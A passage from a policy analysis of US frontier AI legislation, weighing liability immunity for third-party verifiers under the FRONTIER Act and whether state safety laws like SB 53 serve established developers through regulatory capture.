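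The case for some protection is strong. Suppose that a developer's model has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and that a court would hold the verifier responsible in one in ten such disasters. The verifier's expected liability is $500,000 a year, which a $3 million fee could cover. But a firm with $20 million in assets could not pay a $1 billion judgment and might not find an insurer that would. Capping its liability at $50 million would reduce the expected cost to $25,000 a year while leaving victims a claim. Near-total immunity takes away more of victims' rights than solving this problem requires.

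As further safeguards, the bill requires verifiers to show independence from the AI industry and requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office adds that Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of preemption but does not mention the immunity, which PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an outside summary, does describe. The omission makes the immunity easier to overlook, but it is weak evidence of who wanted the clause.

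Fathom, the group that had sponsored California's certification bill and hoped to become a certifier, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and had an interest in the market it would create. No public document shows that Fathom asked for immunity. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the licensing system on its merits, arguing that standards could change with the technology instead of being fixed in statute. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the revisions, according to a release from Jay Obernolte's office.

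LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so the immunity has had no effect yet. Committee testimony could show whether verifiers or insurers asked for it and whether they would have accepted a cap.

### Do safety rules protect the leading developers?

The opposite charge resembles Stigler's original theory. A safety rule costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one, so established companies might welcome rules that discourage new competitors. In November 2025 Transformer published a draft of President Trump's order on state AI laws, which blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws in California and Colorado. Investors had made similar accusations since 2023. Wei and colleagues cite Marc Andreessen and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, among those whose accusations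 seemed self-serving.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the more general argument that hasty AI laws invite capture because officials depend on dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central regulator would also attract incumbents outside AI development, including doctors, lawyers, schools and media companies, that want protection from AI.

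OpenAI's record gives the accusation some support. CSIS notes that in 2023 the company openly called for licensing powerful models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, but none of the state laws requires developers to get a license, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The FRONTIER Act would license only verifiers.

SB 53's thresholds fit the accusation less well. Its main duties and fines apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model above its computing threshold. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models that large, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers seldom publish their computing figures, so the estimates probably miss some models, but the law does not reach most startups.

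The FRONTIER Act would reach some companies with much less revenue. If an outside audit costs $2 million a year, a developer with just over $50 million in revenue over three years would spend $6 million on audits, or about 12% of that revenue. But the bill requires audits only if the developer also spent at least $1 billion on AI in the same period, so the audits would add at most 0.6% to its spending. That expense is unlikely to stop a company that can raise $1 billion. The U.S. House text also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt more companies over time but not add smaller ones.

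The companies' requests also count against the charge. Established companies seeking a barrier to entry would usually want stricter rules for newcomers, but developers and trade groups mostly asked legislators to weaken the bills. Anthropic is a partial exception because, in Illinois, it supported yearly audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Of the three experts who discussed competition with Wei and colleagues, one thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost billions. Another thought companies were not seeking such barriers yet because they had not made AI profitable, an argument that has weakened as their revenue has grown.

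In their book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that the old picture of incumbents inevitably obtaining barriers to entry is increasingly hard to reconcile with reality. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had earlier noted that large textile companies stopped seeking changes to a workplace cotton dust standard once they had met it, and concluded that they valued the barrier it created. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing policy could also explain why the companies stopped. It is similarly hard to infer the motives of AI companies that endorse rules they already follow.

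Anthropic responds to the charge by saying it wants rules only for the largest companies, including itself. Its 2025 proposal for a transparency law, as quoted by CSIS, would apply "only to the largest AI systems and developers." Unlike the state bills, the proposal did not require developers to secure their model weights. These facts are good evidence against the claim that the company is trying to shut out startups.

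It is harder to answer the claim that a company might use safety rules against rivals of similar size. Anthropic said openly that SB 53 would stop competitors from cutting back their safety programs. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors must match them. According to a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. A testing requirement would cost the other four more, but that would also be true of a worthwhile safety rule. To prove capture, the accusers would have to show that the required testing costs more than it is worth.

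The accusers' own influence deserves the same scrutiny. Transformer reported that the draft order's argument about interstate commerce closely resembled one Andreessen Horowitz had published two months earlier. The firm had a motive because the order would have weakened state rules, and it invests in companies that would benefit from fewer of them. But the resemblance doesn't show that the firm supplied the text, since government lawyers could have reached the same argument themselves.
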